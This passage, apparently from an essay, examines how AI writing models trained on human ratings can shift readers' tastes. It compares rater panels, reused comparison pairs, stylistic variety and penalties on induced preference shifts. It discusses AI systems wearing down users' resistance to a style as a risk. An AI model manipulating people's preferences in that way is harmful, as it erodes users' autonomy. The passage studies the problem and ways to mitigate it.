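Collecting ratings from people who have read little AI writing can weaken the loop. If the model's writing caused the whole change in the ten-round example, such a panel would still prefer A by 55% to 45%. But training on the panel's ratings favours the taste of people who avoid chatbots, who may also differ from other readers in age, occupation or attitude to technology. These people will be harder to find as AI's habits spread through human speech and writing. They will also lack any practice that readers need to appreciate style A.

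Developers could also continue training on ratings from earlier years. This favours the tastes of the people the company hired or served then, and old ratings don't cover new kinds of writing. A whole public could then suffer the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe for a single user.

Old comparisons are more useful for detecting change. The developer could show the same pairs of texts to new but similar raters every year. If A won 55% of the comparisons in the first year and 84% in the tenth, the raters must have changed, because the texts were the same. If the panel with little exposure to AI writing judged the same pairs and its support for A rose from 55% to 60%, changes in the wider culture would account for about five of the 29 points, and AI writing might account for the other 24. The developer would still have to find out whether those 24 points came from readers learning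 something.

Deliberate variety prevents some of the drift, but it lowers approval immediately. If the model writes A 55% of the time and sends each text to a random reader, only 50.5% of readers get the style they prefer (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% when everyone gets A. By the tenth round, the gap has grown to 50.5% versus 84%, so a company that judges its models by approval has a strong reason to give up variety.

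A 55:45 split favours the present balance of tastes. An equal split favours the minority, because style B then appears more often than its share of support would justify, and more readers switch to it than away from it. Either way, somebody has to choose which styles to include, and neither split helps readers who prefer a third style, C, if it is left out. Giving each reader their preferred style would avoid both the lost approval and the changes in taste, but Qiu and colleagues warn that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

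A developer could instead penalise a model for changing people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before release, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. The developer compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts" and penalises the system for departing from them. In the paper's tests, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those without it. The method relies on an assumed model of how people choose, as do other methods that infer preferences from behaviour.

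The penalty favours whichever tastes the developer treats as safe. The paper uses two standards, the preferences users had at the start and those they would develop if the system recommended items at random. For prose, a developer might replace random recommendations with a sample of books from a public library, which would favour the tastes of the librarians and publishers who selected them. A penalty based on readers' starting preferences would protect them from a model that wears down their resistance to style A, but it would equally penalise one that taught them to hear the metre in a poem.
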